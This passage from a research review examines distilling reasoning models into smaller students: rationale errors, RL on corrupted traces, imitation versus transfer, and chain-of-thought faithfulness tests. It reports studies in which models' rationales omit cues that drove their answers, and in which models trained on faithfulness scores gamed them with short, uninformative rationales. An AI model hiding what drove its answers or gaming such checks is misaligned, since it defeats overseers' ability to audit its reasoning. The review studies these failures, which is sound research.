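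On 1,273 test questions, distillation raised accuracy from 72.9% to 76.3% with one answer per question, and from 74.7% to 84.4% with a majority vote over 64 answers. The student's confidence also matched its accuracy better. But the share of wrong steps in its rationales, excluding uncertain steps, rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher. The student's rationales shortened from an average of 8.8 steps to 7.0, but the number of wrong steps in each rose from about 2.4 to 3.2.

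Keeping only right answers doesn't remove the problem. On the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after distillation, the rationale error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A developer who filters these rationales by their final answers and trains another model on them would pass on many of the errors.

A language model is a fallible judge, so the researchers tested several ways in which it could have produced the result by itself:

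- When the judge couldn't see the correct answer, the error rate still rose from 28.8% to 46.2%.
- When a model rewrote each student's steps in the other's style, the gap remained at about 19 points.
- Two other judges found smaller increases of about 8 points, although they declined to label more than half of the steps.
- A clinician who labelled 150 steps without knowing their source found errors in 27.4% before distillation, 40.7% after it and 2.4% for the teacher.

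The exact rates depend heavily on the judge and on how the text is divided. With sentence-sized pieces, the rates were 60.1% and 77.5%. The direction of the difference is much more certain, because every judge and the clinician agreed on it.

#### How accuracy could rise while the steps got worse

Distillation mostly changed which of the options the student was already producing won the majority vote. It turned 159 wrong votes into right ones, and in 123 of these the right option had already been in second place. It also turned 40 right votes into wrong ones. A small shift in probability is enough to change which of four options the student chooses, but a rationale contains many claims about symptoms and mechanisms, and checking the chosen letter doesn't check them. The researchers suggest that the student learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to get each claim right.

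The student might also have chosen an option first and then produced a rationale to justify it. The researchers rejected this explanation because distillation lowered the probability the student gave its eventual answer, both before the rationale (0.64 instead of 0.75) and at the lowest point during it (0.49 instead of 0.69). They measured this by stopping each rationale after every step, adding "The answer is (" and reading the model's probabilities for the four letters. The student also settled on its answer slightly later, after 1.69 steps on average instead of 1.35.

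Even so, 0.64 is far above the 0.25 expected from guessing, and the student usually settled on an answer within the first two of about seven steps. Most of the rationale came after that point, so errors there were unlikely to change the answer. Tests of reliance are needed to determine whether editing those steps would have changed it.

#### Other students and subjects

The researchers repeated the audit with other students on 500 of the questions.

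| Student | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Wrong steps before (%) | Wrong steps after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6 | 76.6 | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 80.8 | 31.5 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8 | 84.2 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 | 73.6 | 31.2 | 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6 | 67.6 | 56.5 | 49.1 |

The increase was smaller in the larger Qwen students, and the weakest student, Mistral-7B, improved on both measures. It may have known so little medicine at the start that the teacher's rationales taught it some facts. On grade-school science questions, the error rate barely changed (9.2% before and 8.6% after). On GSM8K, it rose from 6.7% to 11.3%, but the teacher's own steps contained more errors than the untrained student's.

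A reader would get little warning that the student's medical rationales had become less accurate. Far more of their steps were wrong after distillation, but the student used words such as "may" and "likely" about as often as before. Within a rationale, these words still marked the weaker claims.

### Does reinforcement learning repair the steps?

Many developers follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which could correct what a student learned from bad rationales. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested this on OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. They inserted six kinds of error into GSM8K solutions, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried each error through the later steps. They varied the type, position and proportion of errors, and deliberately mismatched some traces and answers, to produce 360 corrupted training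 sets plus the original. They fine-tuned the model on each set, then rewarded it for right answers to the original problems.

A question counted as solved if at least one of two attempts was right. Fine-tuning on the original solutions gave a solve rate of 43.6%, and fine-tuning on fully corrupted sets gave 13.8% on average. After reinforcement learning, the average was about 60% at every level of corruption. The worst run that started from corrupted solutions finished only 1.8 points below the run that started from the originals.

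A model fine-tuned on just eight short examples of false addition, such as "655 + 115 = 26", scored 69.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 60.7% when it was first fine-tuned on the full set of correct solutions. Reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning reached 35.0%. Misra and colleagues infer that the model learns the form of a solution from fine-tuning and the reasoning from reinforcement learning. Formatting probably explains part of the gap between the models with and without fine-tuning, because the scoring program accepted only answers after a row of hash signs. With 32 attempts per question, the model without fine-tuning reached 80.1%, and no other model beat it by as much as ten points.

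The title's claim that the model "unlearns" corrupted reasoning goes further than the evidence, because the researchers scored only final answers. A model could hardly reach 60% on multi-step arithmetic if most of its steps contained the inserted errors, so many of the steps presumably improved, but the researchers didn't measure how many.

In the maze study, Valmeekam and colleagues did check the traces after reinforcement learning. The model trained on swapped traces from mazes without loops improved its accuracy on such mazes from 83.3% to 99.5%, but none of its traces became valid. The model trained on correct traces from mazes with random walls improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. That share stayed at about 98% for the model trained on correct traces from mazes without loops. Rewarding the right answer does not train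 a model to correct its steps if it can reach the answer without correct ones.

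## Does a student acquire the teacher's reasoning or copy its form?

A student can write invalid steps before a right answer, and it can learn from traces that researchers have deliberately damaged. Higher accuracy after distillation therefore doesn't show that the student reasons like its teacher. It may have copied the teacher's style, with long solutions full of "wait" and "alternatively", and improved for some other reason. To tell which happened, we need tests where a student that had learned the teacher's reasoning would perform differently from one that had only copied its style.

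| Test | If the student learned to reason | If it copied the form |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar problems | It improves on kinds of problem that were not in its training set | It improves only on problems like those in training |
| Many attempts | It solves problems that the untrained model misses in hundreds of attempts | The untrained model catches up when both get enough attempts |
| Solution structure | It breaks problems down and checks steps as the teacher does | It adds the teacher's phrases to solutions built like its old ones |
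| Effort | It writes more when a problem needs more work | It writes more on everything |
| Key sentences | It attends to the same steps as the teacher | Its attention stays as it was |

A student that copied the form of the teacher's reasoning well enough would also match the teacher's structure and pattern of attention, so failing tests of these similarities is stronger evidence against transfer than passing them is for it. Copying alone is much less likely to produce success on unfamiliar problems or on problems that the untrained model never solves.

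### Style without facts in 2023

The best-known evidence for imitation predates reasoning models. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's replies in conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

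The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, Meta's LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time before training and 81% after the most training. ChatGPT, asked a second time, used one 83% of the time. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. One student, asked to explain how one learning algorithm improves on another, wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

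The same model could learn facts from more suitable material. It scored 27 after training on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitating one narrow ability is feasible, but imitating ChatGPT as a whole is not, and that training on general conversations did not improve problem solving either. DeepSeek's students later showed that a large set of reasoning traces can greatly improve problem solving, so the 2023 result is now better evidence about general conversations as training material than about distillation.

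### Does effort rise with difficulty?

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, argue that reasoning students are mimics too. The first phrase in the title comes from a Chinese story about someone who copied the walk of the people of Handan and forgot his own. They tested 14 models on arithmetic, logic, relational reasoning and commonsense problems for which an earlier study had timed people. For each problem i, they took the number of tokens C_i that a model wrote and the time T_i that people needed, and calculated the correlation across problems:

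r = Corr(log C_i, log T_i)

A value of 1 means the two logarithms rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.64 and its six students averaged 0.34. Instruction-trained versions of the students' original models averaged 0.53, so the students matched human effort less well than similar models without distillation.

Hu, Peng and colleagues also report that distillation multiplies the length of a student's output by about 2.44 regardless of difficulty. This doesn't fit their main result, because multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same constant to every log C_i and leaves r unchanged, so a student that did this would still score 0.53. The 2.44 comes from comparing each model's average tokens per unit of accuracy across six pairs of models, so it can't show whether the increase varies between problems.

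Their explanation is that reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, teaches a model when to think hard. But DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, scored 0.56, close to the instruction-trained models and not far below DeepSeek-R1. So most of the match with human effort doesn't seem to require reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

#### Is this a fair test of reasoning?

The correlation measures whether a model uses more tokens on the problems that take people longer, which is only loosely related to whether it reasons well. People did worst on the relational problems (72% correct), while the students did worst on the commonsense ones (67%). The students were more accurate on average than the instruction-trained models (90.0% versus 85.7%), even though their token use matched people's time less closely.

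Question length can create a correlation by itself, because a long question takes people longer to read and gives a model more to restate. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), question length correlated at 0.67 with people's response times, and the researchers removed its effect before comparing models with people. The formula above does not correct for question length.

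The size of r also depends on the task and on how researchers average the data. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models on one set of puzzles. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of content moderation, found a correlation of 0.15 to 0.19 across individual decisions but a far higher one across averages for each kind of decision. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that trace length followed difficulty only on problems close to a model's training data, so a high r may partly reflect the model's familiarity with the problems.

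For distillation, comparing students with their teacher is more relevant than comparing them with people. Hu, Peng and colleagues made this comparison, standardising lengths within each task. The students' effort had a correlation of 0.32 with DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 0.39 for the instruction-trained models. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the students had learned which problems require the most effort from their teacher.

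Students do adjust their effort on a coarser scale. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on 920 of DeepSeek-R1's traces, one for each AIME problem from 1983 to 2023. The table shows the average length of the student's solutions on MATH-500 and two much harder competitions.

| Average length (tokens) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
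|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 603 | 1,148 | 969 |
| After distillation | 4,239 | 13,975 | 16,609 |
| Increase | 7 times | 12 times | 17 times |

A student that simply wrote more on every problem would show a similar increase in each column. Some of the extra length on hard problems may come from long failed attempts, so the table is better evidence against a fixed multiplier on length than for good judgement about effort.

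### Unfamiliar problems

The same student also improved on problems outside its training set. Its accuracy rose from 16.8% to 61.2% on AIME 2024 and from 1.9% to 34.6% on HMMT 2025. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, it rose from 34.9% to 60.0%, although all 920 training problems were in mathematics.

Base models gain from almost any orderly solutions, so a better comparison for the student is three models that other groups trained from the same base by reinforcement learning, without a teacher's traces. One of them scored 57.7% on GPQA Diamond, almost as high as the student, but only 41.9% on AIME 2024 and 20.9% on HMMT. Another scored higher on AIME 2024 (50.6%) but lower on the other two tests. The teacher's traces therefore seem to have added a lot in competition mathematics and little in science.

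Hu, Lu and colleagues also tested whether the student depended on its teacher's vocabulary. They prevented the student from writing words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which it used about as often as DeepSeek-R1 did. Its accuracy dropped but stayed comparable, and it found other ways to question a step or change its approach. It had evidently learned to do these things, not just to write the words that usually accompany them.

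### Problems that the untrained model never solves

A model will sometimes solve a problem that it usually gets wrong. If it succeeds with probability p in one attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, known as *pass@k*, is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If distillation only made the untrained model's rare good solutions more common, the student would be ahead after one attempt, but the untrained model would catch up as the number of attempts grew.

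Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern after reinforcement learning. On the Minerva benchmark, for example, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. By contrast, DeepSeek's 7B student had a pass@k well above that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it started from, at every k they tried.

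This is strong evidence that distillation can give a model an ability it lacked, but it comes from a single student. Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k when a program checks only the final answer. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand in the base and reinforcement-trained models and found at least one sound solution for most of the problems that these models rarely solved.

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) trained a student only on questions that the untrained model could already solve at least occasionally, so that it would learn the teacher's reasoning patterns but no new knowledge. Its accuracy rose, but when given many attempts it did not solve meaningfully more problems than before training, whereas DeepSeek's student did. They conclude that a student becomes able to solve more problems only when the traces contain new knowledge.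 However, DeepSeek's large collection of traces presumably also contained harder problems and a greater variety of methods, and either could explain the difference.

#### How accuracy can rise while range shrinks

On-policy distillation has given mixed results on this test. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, studied eight student-teacher pairs. Accuracy with one attempt rose in all eight. With the largest number of attempts, up to 1,024, it rose in all four pairs tested on programming or factual questions but fell in three of the four tested on mathematics. One student gained 7.8 points on AIME 2024 with one attempt and lost 16.7 with 1,024.

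Training can raise a student's accuracy on a single attempt while making it less likely to solve hard problems over many attempts. Suppose it raises the student's chance of solving an easy problem from 50% to 70% and lowers its chance on a hard one from 1% to 0.1%. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from about 25% to 35%. With 256 attempts, the student is almost certain to solve the easy problem either way, but its chance of solving the hard one falls from 92% to 23%. Ge and colleagues prove that training can have this effect even when the teacher is better than the student at every problem. So a stronger teacher and a higher score are not enough to show that the student can solve anything new.

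### The structure of a solution

*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2025) compares solutions by their structure. It uses a language model to turn each trace into a tree of partial solutions and a list of moves between them. In the carpet problem, the area of 165 would be one node, and the answer, 149, would be another that depends on it. Going from 165 to 149 is a calculation, returning to 165 to check it is a verification, and returning to try another method is a backtrack.

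*Tree similarity* depends on how many nodes someone would have to add or delete to turn one tree into the other. *Jump similarity* compares how often one kind of move follows another. Both equal 1 for a perfect match. The table compares DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5-14B and with DeepSeek's 14B student. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24.

| Similarity to the teacher | Qwen2.5-14B | 14B student |
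|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, trees | 0.715 | 0.728 |
| MATH-500, jumps | 0.771 | 0.878 |
| Game of 24, trees | 0.360 | 0.426 |
| Game of 24, jumps | 0.873 | 0.905 |

The student was closer to its teacher on all four measures. Its moves on MATH-500 changed most clearly, while the way it broke those problems down hardly changed. In human checks, the language model converted only about 80% of MATH-500 traces correctly, so a difference of 0.013 between trees means very little.

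The measures also don't account for the content of each step. A student that checked 11 × 15 and one that only wrote "let me check" could get the same score. Zeng and colleagues found that the students explored, verified and backtracked more, but that the share of their attempted solutions that were correct did not improve. Trying more solutions can still raise accuracy, even if each attempt is no more likely to be correct.

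When two other models received DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces as prompt exemplars for MATH-500, jump similarity rose steadily with the number of exemplars, but tree similarity showed no clear trend and accuracy did not consistently improve. Models seem to pick up a teacher's checking and backtracking more easily than its way of dividing up a problem, whether the traces are used for training or only included in a prompt.

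### Attention to key sentences

Some sentences in a trace, such as those that state a plan or point out a mistake, influence what follows much more than others do. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, tested whether a student learns to focus on the same sentences as its teacher. They mainly wanted to find sentences that a company could delete from its model's traces to stop competitors from distilling the model.

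The teacher was DeepSeek's 7B distilled model, and the student was Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers fed 128 of the teacher's traces to both models and scored each sentence by how much attention it received from later ones, using only the parts of each network that concentrate on a few sentences. After distillation, the correlation between the two models' sentence rankings rose from 0.70 to 0.78 on MATH and from 0.67 to 0.71 on MMLU. The models' lists of the five most important sentences also had about half a sentence more in common, on average.

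Most of the agreement therefore existed before the student saw any of the teacher's traces. The increase may reflect familiarity with this kind of text, because the comparison doesn't include a student trained on a different teacher's traces. The student was also reading its teacher's solutions, so the result doesn't show that it writes or uses such sentences well in its own solutions. Deleting the key sentences from the training traces made distillation less effective, which is better evidence that they matter for training the student.

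### Skills transfer more easily than facts

Ordinary benchmarks mix reasoning with knowledge. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated them with an artificial task. A "fact" is a table that assigns a random digit to each pair of digits, so a model can't work out an entry that it hasn't learned. A "skill" is the ability to combine results from these tables in the right order. Writing ∘ for a table lookup, the two kinds of problem look like this:

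Chain: ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d

Tree: (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d)

In a chain, the model always uses the result it has just calculated, but in a tree it has to return to the result of a ∘ b after working out c ∘ d.

Every student initially knew 20 tables and could solve chains but not trees. One teacher had also learned five new tables, and another had learned to solve trees with the old tables. Tang and Yang then used the usual method, on-policy distillation with reverse KL. The table gives averages for four models.

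| What the teacher could add | Test | Correct in one attempt (%) | Correct at least once in 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving trees | Trees with new shapes | 79.1 | 88.1 |
| New tables | One lookup in a new table | 13.1 | 15.7 |
| New tables | A chain of lookups in new tables | 0.5 | 2.6 |

When the teacher was a copy of the student, accuracy on the new trees was 0.7%. Neither the teacher's training nor the distillation had included trees of these shapes, so the trained teacher's student must have learned a general procedure. This is the clearest demonstration of transfer, because the researchers knew exactly what the student could do beforehand. However, it covers only one narrow skill. The main tests all used seven operations, so they show that the student could handle new arrangements, but not whether it could handle longer problems.

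With the new tables, students copied the form of the teacher's reasoning but not its content. One student formatted every step of a chain correctly and carried each result into the next step, but it wrote 0135 where the table gave 8135.

#### Why the new facts were lost

Because reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, training hardly raises the probability of a digit that the student almost never writes. Switching to forward KL, which uses the teacher's probabilities, raised accuracy on the new tables from 11.0% to 54.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 33.0% to 94.1% for Gemma-2-2B. It made almost no difference whether the student or the teacher had written the training text. The paper's title is too broad, since on-policy distillation can teach facts if the developer uses forward KL.

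This also helps explain the mixed results from 2023. Training on a teacher's text is a form of forward KL, so it can teach the facts in that text. The questions and answers written in the style of Natural Questions probably contained many useful facts, while general conversations contained few.

Tang and Yang found a similar pattern with real questions. They trained one teacher on 809 questions about recent events, after which it answered 84.6% of them correctly. Its student answered 11.3% correctly before on-policy distillation and 9.6% afterwards. A mathematics teacher with 43.8% accuracy on 201 competition problems raised its student's accuracy from 17.4% to 23.9%. This gain of 13 problems closed about a quarter of the gap to the teacher, so skills transferred much less completely than in the artificial task.

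This can be reconciled with the rise in Ge and colleagues' factual tests after many attempts. Their students gained only about one point with a single attempt. The students may have become better at retrieving facts they half knew, and 1,024 attempts at a short answer also allow many chances to guess correctly.

### Gains from switching on a thinking mode

Some apparent transfer is an ability the student already had. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information, such as a worked solution. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines OPSD, a self-distillation method that uses Qwen3 models. These models can write a long reasoning trace before the answer ("thinking on") or answer without one ("thinking off"). In OPSD, the student has thinking off, while the teacher has thinking on and sees the solution.

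The researchers varied the two differences separately. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions with thinking off. Before training, this average was 19.3%.

| Solution that the teacher saw (student's accuracy in %) | Teacher's thinking on | Teacher's thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| For the same problem | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| None | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| For a different problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |

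The solution did not help the student, and the best results came without one. Nearly all of the gain came from the teacher's thinking mode. Students of thinking teachers learned to think even with their own thinking mode off. They wrote about three to six times as much as before, and up to 70% of their outputs contained a stray end-of-thinking marker. The untrained model already scored 63.1% with thinking on, so even the best student recovered only part of an existing ability.

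The gains from a related method, SDPO, did not carry over to unfamiliar problems. Its reported gains in programming came from experiments that trained and tested the model on the same problems with different test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues used separate problems for training and testing, and found that SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 23.1 points on the training problems but lowered it by 2.5 points on new ones. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new problems by 3.7 points.

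The teacher and student had the same weights here, so these results don't show that distillation from a stronger model only switches on a thinking mode. But many students now start with such a mode, so developers should compare a distilled student with the same model before distillation, with thinking both on and off, before attributing any gains to the teacher.

### What has been shown to transfer

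Students clearly acquire a teacher's style and its habit of checking and changing direction. They can also acquire a working skill, as the experiments with artificial trees show under controlled conditions. The results of DeepSeek's 7B student over many attempts suggest that this is likely in ordinary mathematics too. Facts can also transfer, but only if the training text contains them and the training method gives enough weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability.

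There is much less evidence that students learn how their teacher divides up a problem or decides how much work it needs. The small increase in attention to the same sentences doesn't show that they learn either. DeepSeek's 7B student could solve problems that its base model could not, but it was one of the six whose effort matched people's poorly. A student can therefore gain real problem-solving ability without learning from its teacher when to use it.

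## How is faithfulness tested in students, and what do the tests find?

A faithful rationale and an unfaithful one can look identical, so researchers test faithfulness by changing the written steps, the prompt or the question and checking whether the answer or the rationale changes too. They developed most of these tests on ordinary language models, and only a few studies have applied them to distilled students.

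### Cutting the rationale short

Suppose a student solves the carpet problem in two steps, 11 × 15 = 165 and then 165 − 16 = 149. An experimenter deletes the second step and asks for the answer without further steps. If the answer changes, it depended on the deleted step. If the student still answers 149, it may have reached 149 before writing anything, or it may have done the subtraction without writing it down.

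Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this test on an Anthropic model with 175 billion weights in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut each rationale short after each of its sentences in turn and counted how often the model still gave its original answer. The rationale changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. How much the model relied on its rationale was also a poor predictor of how much the rationale improved accuracy. Reliance on a set of logic questions was the second highest of the eight tasks, but writing a rationale raised accuracy on them by only one point.

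Two further tests checked other explanations for why a rationale helps. Replacing the rationale with dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra computation alone did not help. Rewording it made little difference, so its exact wording probably did not carry hidden useful information. Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure. They warn that a rationale can influence an answer without being faithful, or be faithful without influencing it.

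*CRoS* (2026) points out that deleting a step also deletes the information in it, so a changed answer may reflect that loss rather than the step's role in the reasoning. Models rewarded for doing well on such tests learned to write short rationales with fewer informative steps.

### Inserting an error

An experimenter can instead change the first step to 11 × 15 = 155 and let the student continue.

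| What the student writes next | Answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 165 isn't mentioned, and 155 − 16 = 139 | 139 | It followed the error |
| Wait, 11 × 15 is 165, and 165 − 16 = 149 | 149 | It noticed the error and corrected it |
| Jesse needs 149 more | 149 | It ignored the written step |

If a student's reasoning contains an error and the experimenter records only the final answer, a student that corrects the error looks the same as one that ignores the reasoning, even though the first must have used the text in some way. This distinction matters for students of reasoning models, which have learned to question their own steps.

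A student can also rely on a rationale without giving the answer it implies. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, a mistake inserted into the rationale led to an answer of 6%, which was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%. Scores from different versions of the test are hard to compare. *LIFT* (2025), for example, makes the model's choice of words more random after the altered step, so that the model is less likely to return to its original answer. This probably makes answers change more often regardless of what the altered step says.

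### Planting a cue

The previous tests measure reliance. A cue test comes closer to measuring faithfulness, because the experimenter knows something that influenced the answer and can check whether the rationale mentions it. Suppose the student answers 149 to the ordinary carpet problem, but 181 when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is 181. A faithful rationale would mention the professor's opinion as the reason the answer changed. An unfaithful one might leave out the professor and reach 181 by adding 16 for the carpet instead of subtracting it (165 + 16 = 181).

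The experimenter keeps only the questions where the cue changed the answer and calculates:

Admission rate = (switched answers whose rationale credits the cue) / (all switched answers)

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 and found that models' rationales omitted cues that had influenced their answers. Chen and colleagues later applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

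The test covers only the influence the experimenter planted. A student could always mention the professor's opinion and still give rationales that don't show how it solves ordinary problems. Omitting a cue is also different from giving a false reason, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a rationale can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Since most models choose their words partly at random, a student may omit the opinion in one attempt and mention it in the next.

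Models sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the cue. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that adding a neutral phrase to the prompt changed 1% to 4% of answers, while most of their cues changed about 10% to 30%. They also checked for false admissions, where a model credits a cue that did not change its answer. When DeepSeek-R1 credited the professor cue, that cue had changed its answer 63% of the time.

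The result also depends on how admissions are identified. In an earlier study that Young cites, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The type of hint matters too. On a set of logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

### Predicting answers to changed questions

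A rationale should also help a reader predict the student's answers to other questions. If the rationale is to multiply the sides of the room and subtract the carpet Jesse already has, a reader would expect the student to answer 88 for a 9-by-12-foot room and 20 square feet of carpet. The experimenter then asks the student that question to check the prediction. Chua and Evans describe this as counterfactual simulation, in which a person or another model reads an explanation for one question and predicts the answer to a different one. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly treat a self-description as faithful when it matches the model's behaviour on other inputs.

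A rationale can pass this test without influencing the answer, as when it accurately describes a calculation that the student did but never wrote down. But a correct rationale will also predict the answers of any student that is usually right, even one that uses a different method. The changed questions therefore need to be ones on which the stated method and its likely alternatives give different answers. For example, if the experimenter suspects that the student copies numbers from notes in the prompt, the new question should include a note with a wrong number.

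Readers also can't clearly predict a student's behavior from some rationales. For example, a reader can't tell from "165 − 16 = 149" what the student would do with an L-shaped room, so the reader has to supply the general rule and may be testing that rule instead of the rationale.

### Which tests suit which students

The order in which a student learned to write its answer and rationale determines which tests make sense.

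| Training format | Cut the rationale or insert an error? | Plant a cue? | Predict changed answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale, then answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer, then rationale | No, the answer is already written | Yes | Yes |
| Answer and rationale as separate tasks | No, the answer run contains no rationale | Yes, with the cue in both runs | Yes |
| Answer only | No rationale to test | No rationale to test | No rationale to test |

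When a student writes its answer before its rationale, editing the rationale can't change the answer, so the measured reliance is zero whether or not the student is faithful. An experimenter could move the rationale in front of the answer and repeat the test, but this would measure how the student behaves in a format it did not learn.

Hsieh and colleagues' two-task students need particular care in testing because they write the answer and the rationale in separate runs. If the professor's opinion appears only in the answer prompt, the student cannot mention it in the rationale. If it appears in both prompts, a rationale that credits the professor shows only that the opinion affected the rationale run. To find out whether it also affected the answer, the experimenter has to compare answers with and without the opinion in the prompt.

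Reasoning models complicate these tests further because they often write a long trace, then a short explanation, and then the answer. Editing only the short explanation leaves the original calculation in the trace, where the student can still use it.

### A convincing rationale can still be unfaithful

Some studies skip these interventions and use a language model to judge whether the rationale supports the answer. This measures *consistency*, not faithfulness. The judge has only the text, so it can't distinguish a student that calculated 149 from one that copied it from a note and then wrote a matching calculation.

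*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, gives an example of the mislabelling. It reports that "faithfulness" generally fell during reinforcement learning, but it measured the share of responses whose trace was correct and consistent with the answer. That share doesn't show what determined the answer, though a fall in it still matters because a user may receive an answer that contradicts the reasoning above it.

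A cue test can still use a judge. The experimenter has already established that the cue changed the answer, so the judge only decides whether the rationale mentions that effect.

### How much do students rely on their rationales?

The most direct comparison of students with other models comes from Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*. They tested three of DeepSeek's distilled students, three instruction-tuned models and two reasoning models on multiple-choice questions about commonsense, logic, reading and science. They asked for an answer before the rationale and after each step, and followed the model's confidence in the answer it eventually gave:

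c_i = Pr(A | P, r₁ … r_i)

Here P is the prompt, A is the final answer, and r₁ to r_i are the first i steps. The probabilities of the available options add up to 1. If the carpet problem had four options, a student's confidence in 149 might rise from 0.25 before any steps to 0.60 after the multiplication and 0.97 after the subtraction. Another student might start at 0.95 and stay there, which would suggest that the written steps made little difference.

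The students changed their first answers after the rationale in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for reasoning models. The students' confidence also rose clearly over the course of their rationales, while that of instruction-tuned models stayed mostly flat. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that distilled students depend heavily on their rationales.

The students' first answers were often no better than guesses, however. The table shows accuracy before and after the rationale.

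| Accuracy before → after (%) | CSQA | StrategyQA | Law school test, reading | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 87 → 86 | 69 → 78 | 87 → 82 | 36 → 47 |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning model) | 85 → 84 | 71 → 78 | 86 → 89 | 42 → 63 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 19 → 86 | 47 → 78 | 86 → 86 | 38 → 61 |
| DeepSeek's 7B student | 20 → 66 | 48 → 59 | 17 → 62 | 23 → 60 |

CSQA questions have five options, so random guessing would give 20% accuracy. If a student first guesses and later gives an unrelated answer, the two will differ about 80% of the time. The 65% therefore doesn't mean that the students usually started with more than a guess and then reasoned their way to a better answer.

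The 32B student's results suggest a problem with the test's format. Without a rationale, it answered 86% of the reading questions correctly but only 19% of the commonsense questions, although it presumably had the knowledge to do better. DeepSeek trained these students to write a trace before every answer, so they may have done badly simply because a request to answer immediately was unfamiliar. They need the trace to answer well in their usual format, but the comparison probably overstates how much of the reasoning happens in the text.

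Confidence often jumped near the end of the trace, frequently at the last step. That step often states the answer, so the student may just have been reading the answer there. Lewis-Lim and colleagues instead take the late jump as a sign that the whole rationale was necessary.

#### Looking for the answer inside the network

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used a *logit lens* instead of asking for an early answer. The lens converts a network's internal activity into probabilities for the next token, which they used to estimate when the correct answer became likely. They then checked whether that answer had appeared in the trace yet. If the lens already gave 149 while the student was still multiplying 11 by 15, that step would count as a mismatch.

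| Share of steps that matched (%) | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 72.4 | 50.1 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek's student | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.7 |

Distillation had no consistent effect. Across all nine models, 58% of the mismatches came at steps the model wrote after the lens reading had stopped changing. Replacing the text of these steps barely affected accuracy, so much of it seems to have been unnecessary for the answer.

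The lens detects only the correct answer, so a student that had already reached a wrong one would appear not to have reached any. The instruction-tuned models are also not the exact ones DeepSeek's students started from. But the results make it less likely that students generally reach their answers only in the last written step.

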